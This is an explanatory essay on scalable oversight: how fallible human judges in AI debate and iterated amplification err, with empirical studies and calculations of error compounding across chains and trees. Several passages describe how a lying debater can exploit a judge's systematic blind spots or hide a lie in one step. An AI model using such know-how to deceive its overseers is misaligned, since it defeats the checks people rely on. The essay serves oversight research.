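# Fallible judges in debate and recursive checking: how single-step errors compound and how protocols tolerate them

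## Debate, recursive checking and the assumption of a judge who never errs

AI debate and recursive checking are two proposed methods for supervising AI work that a person may lack the time or skill to check in full, such as a proof of several thousand pages or the code and analysis behind a research paper. Both methods divide the work into pieces small enough to judge. In debate, a second AI system looks for a flaw and leads the person to it. In recursive checking, assistants answer many small questions and somebody combines the answers. The judge is the person who rules on the pieces, or a model standing in for that person.

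The guarantees for debate and recursive checking come from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to solve and how hard solutions are to check. These guarantees are strong, but the basic ones assume a judge who gets every small piece right. Real judges get some pieces wrong, so it matters where the assumption enters.

### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover but can ask it randomly chosen questions. Suppose Ann claims she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, which Ben can't do. Ben tosses a coin out of her sight to decide which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. If Ann's claim is true, she answers correctly every time. If it is false, she can only guess, and her chance of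 getting ten cups in a row right is 1 in 1,024, so ten correct answers give Ben good evidence that she has an ability he lacks.

Such a procedure needs two properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, any prover has only a low probability of getting it accepted. Ben's test has both, and adding cups improves its soundness because each toss is independent. The test also requires Ben to remember which bottle he poured from, a condition so easy to meet here that it would normally go unstated.

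Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs let a fast verifier check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time. ("Fast" and "modest" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) One example is working out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves.

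However, the protocols behind this result require a problem stated in exact mathematical form, which isn't possible for a question such as whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems become false once the computation may consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. They get around this by making two provers compete. A single prover can still be enough in special cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a proof system for computations whose outcome stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are corrupted. The verifier asks on the order of σ/ε questions to reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to 2^−σ, so a computation that tolerates half as much corruption requires about twice as many questions.

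### The debate game

Complexity theorists had studied competing provers since 1981, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this kind of competition to train AI systems. Two systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues leave to be tested by experiment.

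A disputed sum shows the mechanism. A firm has eight invoices, for 14, 9, 22, 5, 17, 8, 11 and 6 dollars. The true total is 92 dollars, but Alice claims it is 102, and Bob disputes her claim. The judge does not want to add up the whole list.

Alice has to split her claim, so she says the first four invoices come to 50 dollars and the last four to 52. The judge checks only that these add up to 102. If they didn't, Alice would lose at once. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, who has added up the invoices, points to the second. Alice then says the fifth and sixth invoices come to 25 dollars and the last two to 27. Bob points to the 27. Alice says the seventh invoice is for 11 dollars and the eighth for 16, and Bob points to the eighth. The judge looks at that one invoice, sees that it is for 6 dollars, and rules for Bob.

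Alice could have put the lie somewhere else, but she could not have removed it, because a wrong total needs a wrong part at every level. If she had claimed 92 and split it honestly, Bob would have had nothing false to point to. The judge did three small additions and looked at one invoice.

In the theory, the amount on that invoice is a step, the smallest piece of an argument that goes to the judge on its own. The debate had a depth of three, since Alice split a claim three times, and a branching of two, since each split gave two sub-claims. The aggregation rule, which turns the answers to sub-claims into an answer to the claim, was addition. Twenty splits would be enough to narrow a million invoices down to one. Irving and colleagues use the same halving to settle how many primes there are up to some huge number, and at the end the judge tests one number for primality.

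The full case for or against a claim is a tree of points and counterpoints, usually far too large to show to anyone. A debate follows a single branch, chosen by two parties who both want to win. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the same arrangement for training AI systems, with human judges ruling only on the final sub-problem.

A judge working alone can settle only questions whose answers are easy to compute. A judge who is shown a proposed solution can settle any question whose solutions are easy to check, as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve. If an opponent may reply, the judge can settle claims of the form "there is a move that no reply defeats", and each further round adds another move or reply to the claim. Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE when the number of rounds may grow with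 the length of the question, again no faster than a fixed power of that length. They call this an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to get that far.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls too strong an assumption. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the honest debater win with a realistic amount of computing, though for a narrower class of problems. When the judge's answers are fixed, these protocols use a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

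A newer paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts every bit that the verifier reads. It uses a form of debate known as cross-examination. Alice writes down the value of every logic gate in a computation (a gate takes two bits and returns one), Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, and the verifier checks only that gate. For a computation of m gates, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits. With a million gates that is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate. The other three are the gate's two inputs and its output, and the verdict on the whole computation depends on them. If the step is a human judgment instead of a logic gate, no other judgment in the debate can outvote a bad one, because the verifier checks only one step.

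### Recursive checking without an opponent

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which does not use a second debater. A person, H, faces a question too hard to answer directly, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. H splits it into smaller questions about how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong. Copies of an AI assistant, X, answer these, and H combines the answers. X then learns by imitation to directly give the answer that H and the copies reached together, and the improved X is used as the assistant in the next round.

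At the start, X answers at random and H does all the useful work. Once X can answer the simplest questions, H can combine those answers to solve slightly harder ones, which X then learns to answer, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have answered. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines replies, with no outside measure.

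Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of H. In one task, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six bits, and the task is to add up the values of all strings that match a pattern with wildcards. The program replaces the first wildcard with 0 and then with 1, gets the sum for each resulting pattern from X, and adds the two sums. This splits the question in half, as in the invoice dispute, except that X answers both halves. X learned the five tasks almost as fast as a system trained directly on correct answers.

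The judge in these experiments could not err, and whenever the program asked for a single entry of the table, it received the right one. In the task that Christiano and colleagues broke down by depth, accuracy still dropped slightly from one level of the tree to the next, because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below. X made those mistakes, and a person in the role of H would add more.

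Irving and colleagues note that debate and amplification match two equivalent definitions of PSPACE, one based on games of limited length and the other on recursion of limited depth. In theory, they can therefore solve the same problems, but bad judgments affect them differently. A debate's result depends almost entirely on the judgment at the end of the chosen branch, while in amplification every sub-answer feeds into the result.

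### The judge as an oracle

Theorists model the judge in these protocols as an oracle, a black box that answers queries. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define it as a function O that takes a question written as a string of n bits and returns a single bit, the human's yes-or-no judgment. According to the paper, all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgment as a black box. The correct answer to the large question is then whatever a fixed procedure would output if O answered all its queries. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the procedure is a plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning, and one of the queries is whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw.

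In the invoice example, if the eighth invoice has a smudge in front of the 6 and the judge reads 16, then the oracle's answer is 16 and the total in this model is 102. Alice becomes the honest debater, and completeness requires that she win. It is meaningless to say that the judge was wrong, because the model contains no other amount to compare with the judge's reading.

Letting the oracle's answers vary does not change this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a debate protocol for that case, where the goal is to get the probability of each answer right. If three quarters of raters would call the caffeine study flawed, the honest debater gives the probability as three quarters, whether or not the study is flawed.

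The convention is defensible because some questions, such as whether a contract is fair or which transit design suits what a city's people care about, may have no answer apart from what people judge. But the theorems don't cover judges who misjudge plain facts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that in practice the oracle "is likely to be flawed", and they leave open whether debate can cope with wrong answers to some queries. Later work addresses this problem, partly through arguments that stay sound when some steps are wrong and partly through protocols for systematic errors in unknown places.

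The model has no truth separate from the judge's answers. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) add a map v that labels each statement true or false and that neither the prover nor the human verifier can consult during the review. They define completeness and soundness relative to v, so the human can be wrong. Their model excludes statements without a definite truth value. To apply it to a question of value, someone would have to propose and defend a substitute for v, perhaps the answer that the judge would give after long reflection.

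### Four kinds of error

When a judge's verdict can be compared with the truth, it can be wrong in two ways. A false accept passes a flawed step. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts. Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. If the organizer sees no overlap, that is a false accept. A false reject fails a sound step, as when the organizer mistakes two back-to-back sessions for overlapping ones and rejects a good schedule. At the last step of the invoice debate, a false accept lets a lying Alice win, which damages soundness, and a false reject makes an honest Alice lose, which damages completeness.

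Either mistake can be random or systematic. A random error varies from one asking to the next, so asking again can correct it. For example, a tired bookkeeper may read a 3 as an 8, then read it correctly the next morning. A systematic error is one that the judge, or most judges, would repeat whenever the same question came up. For example, a price that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower, but many people think it is back where it started, and asking them again will not help.

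*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human oracle as a function from questions to distributions over answers, since people do not always give the same answer. If the distribution for a yes-or-no question puts 80% on the right answer, the errors are random, and asking enough times will show which answer is right. The errors are systematic if 80% is on the wrong answer, and repetition then only makes that answer look more certain.

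In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues name human evaluators' biases as a source of systematic errors. Irving and colleagues had a similar worry in 2018. If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

Such errors can be observed in their one experiment with debating machines, because the correct answers did not depend on the judge. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels of its image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images.

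With random pixels, the classifier's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate clustered on eights and nines. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably an artefact of a rule that let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the blank paper where an 8 would have had a stroke. Even so, a judge's error rate on randomly chosen steps can be a poor guide to its error rate on the steps a dishonest debater picks.

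## How often people misjudge a single step of an argument

Few experiments have asked people to judge a single step of an argument without seeing the rest. The one closest to debate and recursive checking is by the research organization Ought (2020), which tested whether people who each see a fragment of an argument can together tell a good argument from a bad one. Researchers in mathematics education and psychology have studied related questions using short proofs and single inferences, where the right answer is less open to dispute.

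### Steps of an argument about a film review

For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were meant to be true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The same expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or false, using a few sub-claims, each supported by short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that might rebut each step.

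The judges never saw the review. Some saw the main claim with its sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with its quotes and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the sub-claim was given those quotes. Ought combined these judgments by rejecting the main claim if any step failed.

The analysis covers 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. They contain 207 steps, about four per tree, and Ought collected an average of seven or eight ratings per step. As a baseline, other participants judged the main claims without seeing any argument. They did no better than chance, and when forced to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly.

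Seeing the arguments helped, but how much depended on how Ought combined several ratings of a step into a pass or fail.

| A step passes if | False claims accepted (of 25) | True claims rejected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| almost the lowest rating is above 23% | 1 | 14 |
| the 25th-percentile rating is above 50% | 9 | 12 |
| the median rating is above 75% | 4 | 18 |

The last row follows from the precision and recall that Ought published. The rule in the top row gives the right verdict on 69% of the claims, whereas rejecting every claim would be right 51% of the time. Ought found this rule by searching for settings that worked well on the same data, so its accuracy on new claims is probably lower than 69%. Few of the settings Ought tried gave both high accuracy and few false accepts.

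Ought counted false accepts and false rejects separately, but only for whole claims. One bad step can make an argument fail, so these counts do not show how often a judge accepted a bad step. Some of the errors also weren't the judges' fault. Under the rule in the middle row, mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the quotes contributed substantially to 8 of the 12 false rejects. Ought also decided afterwards that 3 of the 9 claims in the false accepts were not necessarily false.

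The ratings of individual steps varied widely, and judges often disagreed about the same claim given the same evidence. This part of the error looks random, since a different judge might well have answered differently. However, Ought did not ask the same judge about the same step twice, so each judge may have been consistent even though they disagreed with each other.

The judges also tended to believe what the experts had written. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert thought the claim in question was false. Adding judges would average out the scatter but not this shared tendency, so taking each step's mean rating would have produced more false accepts than siding with the doubters did.

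In eight of the nine false accepts, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the sub-claims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the sub-claims connected the excitement to the politics. The judges missed this, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and no quote from the review expressed the gap. Errors like this look systematic, because enough judges missed the same gap for the step to be accepted.

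### Short proofs

The truth of a claim about a film review is sometimes unclear, but there should be less doubt about a proof. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight undergraduates who were taking a first course in writing proofs. Each student judged four short arguments by earlier students for the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the four is a proof. The writer of one of the others argues, in essence, that n² = 3x for some integer x, so n·n = 3x, so 3 divides n. The last inference is unsupported, and justifying it would amount to proving the theorem. The students judged whole arguments, not isolated steps, but the validity of this argument depends on that one inference.

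After a first reading, 15 of the 32 verdicts were right, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". The students then discussed the arguments with the interviewer, read all four again and had to give a definite verdict on each. At the end, 26 verdicts were right and 6 were wrong. Selden and Selden attribute the improvement to further reflection, which the interviewer's questions encouraged. Most of the improvement came from doubts that the students resolved correctly, since the number of wrong verdicts fell only from 8 to 6.

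All the wrong verdicts, at both the start and the end, were false accepts. Three students were unsure about the real proof at first, but none rejected it at either point. The false-accept rate for the 24 verdicts on flawed arguments was 33% after the first reading and 25% after the last.

The argument that fooled the most students at first, four out of eight, starts from the assumption that n² is a multiple of 3. The next line is n = 3m, which is what the argument was meant to prove, and from this it follows that n² = 3(3m²). Apart from a slip in the last line, this proves the converse, that if n is a multiple of 3 then so is n². Most students carefully checked each line against the ones before it and found mostly errors in notation and algebra. Only two of them noticed that the argument proved the wrong theorem. This looks like a systematic error, because students missed the same flaw for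 the same reason. By the end of the interview, however, seven of the eight had rejected the argument.

Counting verdicts without checking the reasons behind them can also make judges look better than they are. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which he and Lara Alcock showed 13 students a single flawed proof. Six students rejected it, but only two had a legitimate reason. The study included no valid proof, so it could not measure false rejects. Weber also cites work by Eric Knuth in which 16 school teachers often accepted flawed arguments, so the difficulty isn't limited to students.

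Professional mathematicians do much better when an argument contains a clear mistake. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two new ones to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates. Three of the six arguments had clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 verdicts, while the undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54, about as often as if they had tossed a coin. The mathematicians may still err sometimes. If each verdict had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, they would get all 36 right about one time in six, and 5% is a high error rate for an argument with hundreds of steps.

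The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments. Five out of 12 rejected the argument that Selden and Selden consider a proof, five out of 12 accepted the one that jumps from n·n = 3x to the conclusion, and they split six to six on the one about the integral of 1/x. Inglis and Alcock regard the validity of these three arguments as contestable, so they do not count either verdict as an error. Mathematicians disagreed less in Weber's own study, where eight of them judged Selden and Selden's four arguments. They were unanimous on two, with one dissenter on another and two on the last.

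Inglis and Alcock suggest two explanations. Some mathematicians may have overlooked a problem that others noticed, in which case a short conversation should bring them to agree. Or mathematicians may have different standards for how much a proof can leave to the reader. One mathematician thought the argument about 1/x was probably valid but worried about assumptions "hidden under the hood".

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept the proof than pure mathematicians. The mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their verdict when given a reason to reject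 it.

If the verdicts had been slips, more of them should have changed. They seem to be stable opinions that the same person would give again, and a majority vote would depend partly on how many applied mathematicians were on the panel. It is harder to say whether the verdicts are errors, because a false accept is a mistake only relative to some standard of proof, and the mathematicians may not have shared one.

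Researchers dispute how far this disagreement extends. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that whether an argument is acceptable depends partly on which mathematician reads it. In a 2016 seminar talk, *Mathematical proof*, Giaquinto argues that the 2013 data do not support the stronger conclusion that there is probably no objective standard of proof.

A later study suggests that ordinary proofs cause little disagreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. According to figures in Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% accepted a proof that relied on a picture, but more than 98% agreed about each of the other three. The mathematicians regarded the computer-assisted and picture proofs as atypical and knew that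 colleagues might judge them differently.

How often people disagree depends heavily on which arguments they judge. The rate can be below 2% for conventional proofs and close to 50% for arguments near the border of what counts as a proof. A debater who can choose what the judge sees will prefer the borderline arguments.

These experiments also contained far more flaws than most real reviews would. Half of Ought's claims were false, and three of Selden and Selden's four arguments were flawed. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that a person auditing AI systems may see material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. False accepts could therefore be more common in real audits than in experiments where judges expect to find flaws.

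### Inferences with a believable conclusion

A syllogism is about as small as a step of reasoning can get. It has two premises and a conclusion, and whether the conclusion follows is a matter of logic alone. Suppose all metals conduct electricity and copper conducts electricity. It doesn't follow that copper is a metal, because the premises allow other things to conduct electricity too. But copper is a metal, which makes the bad inference easy to miss.

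Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this effect, known as belief bias, in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They gave people valid and invalid syllogisms, some of each with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones, and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises. The table shows how often people accepted each type, averaged over three experiments.

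| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid inference | 71% | 10% |

This design measures false accepts and false rejects separately, and both rates depend strongly on whether the conclusion is believable. People accepted 71% of the invalid inferences and rejected 11% of the valid ones when the conclusion was believable, compared with 10% and 44% when it was unbelievable. The average false-accept rate of about 40% is far from the actual rate in either case.

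The errors are systematic, because people's beliefs predict which way they will err. Still, 29% of the answers to invalid inferences with believable conclusions were correct. Where most people get an inference wrong, though, a larger panel would not help.

Psychologists disagree about how belief in a conclusion affects people's judgment of an argument. In the 1983 data, belief changed the acceptance rate for invalid inferences by 61 percentage points, but for valid ones by only 33. A common explanation was that people reason more carefully when they dislike a conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit challenged this in *Assessing the belief bias effect with ROCs* (2010), using signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes between how well a judge can tell valid inferences from invalid ones and how much apparent support the judge requires before accepting an inference.

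Dube and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence in each answer, then used the ratings to trace how correct and false acceptances rise together as the standard for accepting drops. They concluded that people accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable, but are no better or worse at telling good inferences from bad ones. Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disputed the analysis in 2011. Dries Trippas, Simon Handley and Michael Verde found in 2013 that belief did affect accuracy on complex syllogisms, though not on simple ones.

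How a protocol can deal with these errors depends on whether believable conclusions only make judges more lenient or also make them reason less well. If judges are only more lenient, a protocol could ask for confidence ratings and require a higher rating for steps with believable conclusions, much as Ought reduced false accepts by siding with its most sceptical judges. If they also reason less well, a stricter threshold will reject more sound steps without restoring the lost accuracy. In both cases, the designer has to know in advance which conclusions the judges find believable.

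### What a judge loses by seeing a step alone

Some errors in Ought's experiment occurred because the judges could not see all the evidence. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate, but the clues to their age were hard to fit into a short rebuttal.

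Ought uses conditional probabilities to describe the problem. Let S be the claim, q the quote and t the full text of the review. Then P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1. A reader who has only the quote should think the claim is more likely true than not, while a reader of the whole review should be confident that it is false. A rebuttal could be only about 200 characters long, but the context that shows the quote is misleading might be spread over a 5,000-character review.

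A judge who says that the activists are probably at high school is wrong, but has reasoned well from the available evidence. Any other sensible judge with the same quote would make the same error, so the error is systematic. A more careful judge would not help, but a longer passage might. In some cases, Ought thought a quote of about 300 characters would have been enough.

Missing context can also lead judges to reject true claims. One review makes a film sound appealing by describing a woman's run of bad luck, including a scene in which a stranger in a bar spoils the plot of her new book, but it never says outright that the film is good. The appeal comes from the paragraph as a whole, so a few short quotes are weak evidence for the true claim that the review is positive. Such ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 false rejects.

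Proofs have the same problem, even though each line looks more self-contained. Selden and Selden (2000), in *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought*, give the example of a proof about every number x that contains the line "Let x be a number". The line is acceptable only if x has not already appeared in the proof with another meaning, and a judge who sees only that line cannot check this.

A line can also be wrong without affecting the rest of the argument. One of the flawed arguments from the 2003 interviews contains an equation with four mistakes in it, followed by the conclusion that n² is divisible by 3. The argument had already assumed this, so the mistakes don't affect whether the conclusion holds. Most of the students spent a lot of time on the equation without seeming to notice that it was irrelevant. A judge who saw only that line would be right to fail it, and the whole argument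 would then fail under the rule that all steps must hold. That argument deserved to fail for other reasons, but a similar harmless mistake could occur in an otherwise sound argument.

Experienced readers use context when they check a line of a proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that mathematicians check proofs line by line but also divide them into larger modules and take account of the authority behind them. In Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking data, mathematicians moved their eyes back and forth between neighbouring lines more often than undergraduates did, which suggests that they were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. They did not skim the whole proof first; on average, half of their reading time had passed before they looked at the last line. For short proofs like these, the lines just before a step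 may therefore supply much of the context an expert uses, but a judge who sees only those lines could still miss that the argument proves the wrong theorem.

Showing a judge a step alone may help, because a judge who doesn't know what the step is for can't be swayed by whether they like the final conclusion. The syllogism experiments suggest that this protection is limited, because the judge can still be swayed by whether the step's own conclusion is believable.

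Zhang and colleagues cite Ought's results as evidence that splitting a review into smaller checks makes each check easier but introduces new sources of error. Ought's comparison of tree depths is too coarse to measure this trade-off. Judges reached the right verdict on 69% of claims when the tree had a layer of sub-claims, and on 65% when they saw only the main claim and some quotes. That difference is too small to show that the extra layer helped, and some judges of the deeper trees had more text to read.

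## How errors add up when every step is checked

Each extra step gives the judge another chance to err. How much these errors affect the final verdict depends on the number of steps and the aggregation rule. The effect is easiest to calculate for a chain, an argument of n steps that passes only if the judge passes every step.

Let α be the judge's false-reject rate on sound steps and β the false-accept rate on flawed ones. Assume for now that both rates are the same for every step and that errors on different steps are independent.

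### Chains in which every step must pass

A sound argument passes if the judge accepts all n steps, which has probability (1−α)^n. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in a hundred (α = 0.01) will pass a sound 100-step argument only 37% of the time.

If exactly one step is flawed, the argument passes only if the judge misses that flaw and passes the other n−1 steps. The probability of this is β(1−α)^(n−1), which is at most β however long the chain is. The table uses α = 1% and β = 5%.

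| Number of steps | Sound argument passes | Argument with one flaw passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 37% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The asymmetry comes from the rule that every step must pass. A single false reject causes a sound argument to fail, and a longer argument has more steps where this can happen. A false accept does harm only at a flawed step, and adding sound steps adds no flaws. Length therefore reduces completeness but not soundness. If an argument has two flaws, the judge must miss both to accept it, which happens with probability at most β², so a dishonest author does best to put the whole lie into a single step.

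The flawed argument passes less often as the chain grows, but only because the judge ends up rejecting nearly everything. Comparing the two columns shows how strongly a pass supports an answer. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a paper on building reliable procedures from unreliable problem-solvers, derives the rule from Bayes' theorem: a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the probability of a pass if it is right, divided by the probability of a pass if it is wrong. For the chain, this ratio is (1−α)^n / [β(1−α)^(n−1)] = (1−α)/β, which doesn't depend on the number of steps. With the rates in the table, it is about 20.

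When an argument has many steps, a pass from the judge is still good evidence that it is sound, but a fail is only weak evidence that it is flawed. Suppose a reader thinks a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one flaw. If the judge passes it, the reader's confidence that it is sound should rise from 50% to 95%, the same as for a one-step argument. If the judge fails it, confidence should drop only to 39%, because this judge fails 63% of sound arguments of that length. A fail on a one-step argument would lower it to 1%.

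Longer arguments also tend to contain more flaws. If an honest author gets each step wrong 1% of the time, only 37% of the author's 100-step arguments are sound. The judge passes 14% of all the arguments, and 95% of those are sound. A pass is therefore fairly reliable, but the judge also rejects almost two thirds of the sound arguments.

Ought's experiment with film reviews gives a rough idea of how often true claims fail when every step is checked. Under the rule that let only one false claim through, 14 of the 24 true claims failed, with about four steps in each tree. If errors were independent and equally common at every step, the false-reject rate was about 20% per step, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. At that rate, a sound argument of 20 steps would pass about once in 90 attempts. The experts probably caused some of these failures, in which case 20% overstates how often the judges went wrong.

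### When errors come together

The figure of 37% assumes independent errors. Without that assumption we can only give limits, which Aksu calls the serial law. At best, the judge passes a sound chain as often as it passes the least reliable step, here 99% of the time. This would happen if the judge rejected every step on one day in a hundred and made no errors on the other days. At worst, the error rates add up, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). For 100 steps at 1% each the sum is 100%, so the judge might never pass a sound chain. It could reject exactly one step in every sound argument, a different one each time, and still judge 99% of the steps correctly.

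The union bound is useful when the per-step error rates add up to a small total. With a false-reject rate of 0.01% per step, it guarantees that a sound argument of 100 steps passes at least 99% of the time, and assuming independence raises this only to 99.005%. Designers can therefore keep the probability of rejecting a sound argument of n steps to at most δ by keeping the false-reject rate for each step to at most δ/n, however the errors are related. For 100 steps and δ = 5%, the judge may wrongly reject at most one sound step in 2,000. An experiment with a few dozen verdicts is too small to show whether a judge is that reliable.

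Systematic errors can produce the same average pass rate as random errors but have very different consequences. Suppose the judge always rejects a particular 1% of sound steps and accepts all the others. A sound argument with 100 randomly drawn steps still has a 37% chance of passing, because that is the chance that it contains none of the rejected steps. Random errors would give every such argument a 37% chance each time it was submitted, so resubmitting could help. With systematic errors, the 63% of arguments that contain a rejected step fail every time.

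The difference matters even more for false accepts. Suppose β = 5%. If the judge overlooks any given flaw one time in 20, a dishonest author succeeds at most one time in 20. If the judge instead always overlooks one kind of flaw in 20, the average rate still applies to flaws that arise by accident, but an author who knows which kind the judge overlooks can succeed every time, provided the judge passes the sound steps.

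### Trees

Recursive checking produces a tree in which each question above the leaves splits into b smaller ones. Let p be the probability that an answer at a leaf is right, and c the probability that somebody who receives b correct sub-answers combines them correctly. Write r(d) for the reliability of an answer with d levels of splitting below it, so r(0) = p. If errors are independent and one wrong sub-answer is enough to spoil the result, then

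r(d) = c·r(d−1)^b

because all b sub-answers have to be right, and so does the combination.

A tree of depth 4 and branching factor 3 has 81 leaves and 40 nodes where somebody combines answers (27 + 9 + 3 + 1), for 121 nodes in all. Applying the formula four times gives r(4) = c⁴⁰·p⁸¹. If leaves and combinations are each 99% reliable, reliability falls from level to level as follows.

| Levels of splitting below the answer | Nodes that must be right | Reliability |
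|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 4 | 96% |
| 2 | 13 | 88% |
| 3 | 40 | 67% |
| 4 | 121 | 30% |

The decline speeds up because each new level triples the number of leaves. Most errors come from the leaves. At 99% reliability per step, the final answer would be right 67% of the time if only the combinations could fail, but 44% of the time if only the leaves could. If every step were 95% reliable, the whole tree would be right about once in 500 attempts.

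By the union bound, a tree of N nodes errs with probability at most δ if each node errs with probability at most δ/N. For 121 nodes and δ = 1%, that is 0.0083%, or one error in 12,100 judgments. If errors are independent, the exact requirement is almost the same, at one in about 12,040. The binary tree over a million invoices, with 20 levels of splitting, has about two million nodes, so for the same δ each node could err only about once in 210 million judgments.

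Nobody could expect such a low error rate from a person answering once. Asking several people at each node can lower the rate if the errors are random. In a debate, errors don't multiply across nodes because the judge rules only on the end of one path, although the debaters choose that path.

A flatter tree has fewer nodes. If one person combined all 81 leaf answers, there would be 82 nodes, and if each were 99% reliable, the result would be right 44% of the time instead of 30%. But combining 81 answers is harder than combining three, so c would probably fall. We can't use the formula to tell which tree is better without measuring how c depends on b.

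### Hume's argument about judges who are themselves judged

The calculations so far treat the judge's error rate as known. In practice, somebody has to estimate it, and that person can be wrong too. An auditor might rule that the judge is reliable on certain kinds of steps, a second might rule that the first is good at assessing judges, and so on. In 1739, the philosopher David Hume argued that continuing such a series without end would leave no confidence in the original verdict.

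In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that people make mistakes even in mathematics, where the rules themselves are certain. For example, merchants do not simply trust an accountant to add up a long column correctly. Any long addition breaks down into additions of two numbers, and if each of these were certain, the total would be too. Since the total is not certain, Hume concludes that no single addition is certain. In terms of the chain formula, if (1−α)^n is less than 1, then α cannot be zero.

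Hume grants that some checks increase confidence. A mathematician trusts a proof more after each rereading, and more again when colleagues approve it. Hume's regress arises when people check their own reliability instead of the proof. They should remember having been wrong before and lower their confidence accordingly. But their estimate of how often they go wrong is also fallible, so it needs a correction, which is fallible too. Hume thinks each correction must weaken the original belief further, and that no finite quantity can survive endless reductions, so the result would be "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

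He did not think that this happens to anyone. He thought people go on believing things because belief comes more from custom and feeling than from reasoning. After the first or second review, the mind strains to follow, and further doubts have little effect on it. He took this as evidence that reason alone could not sustain belief.

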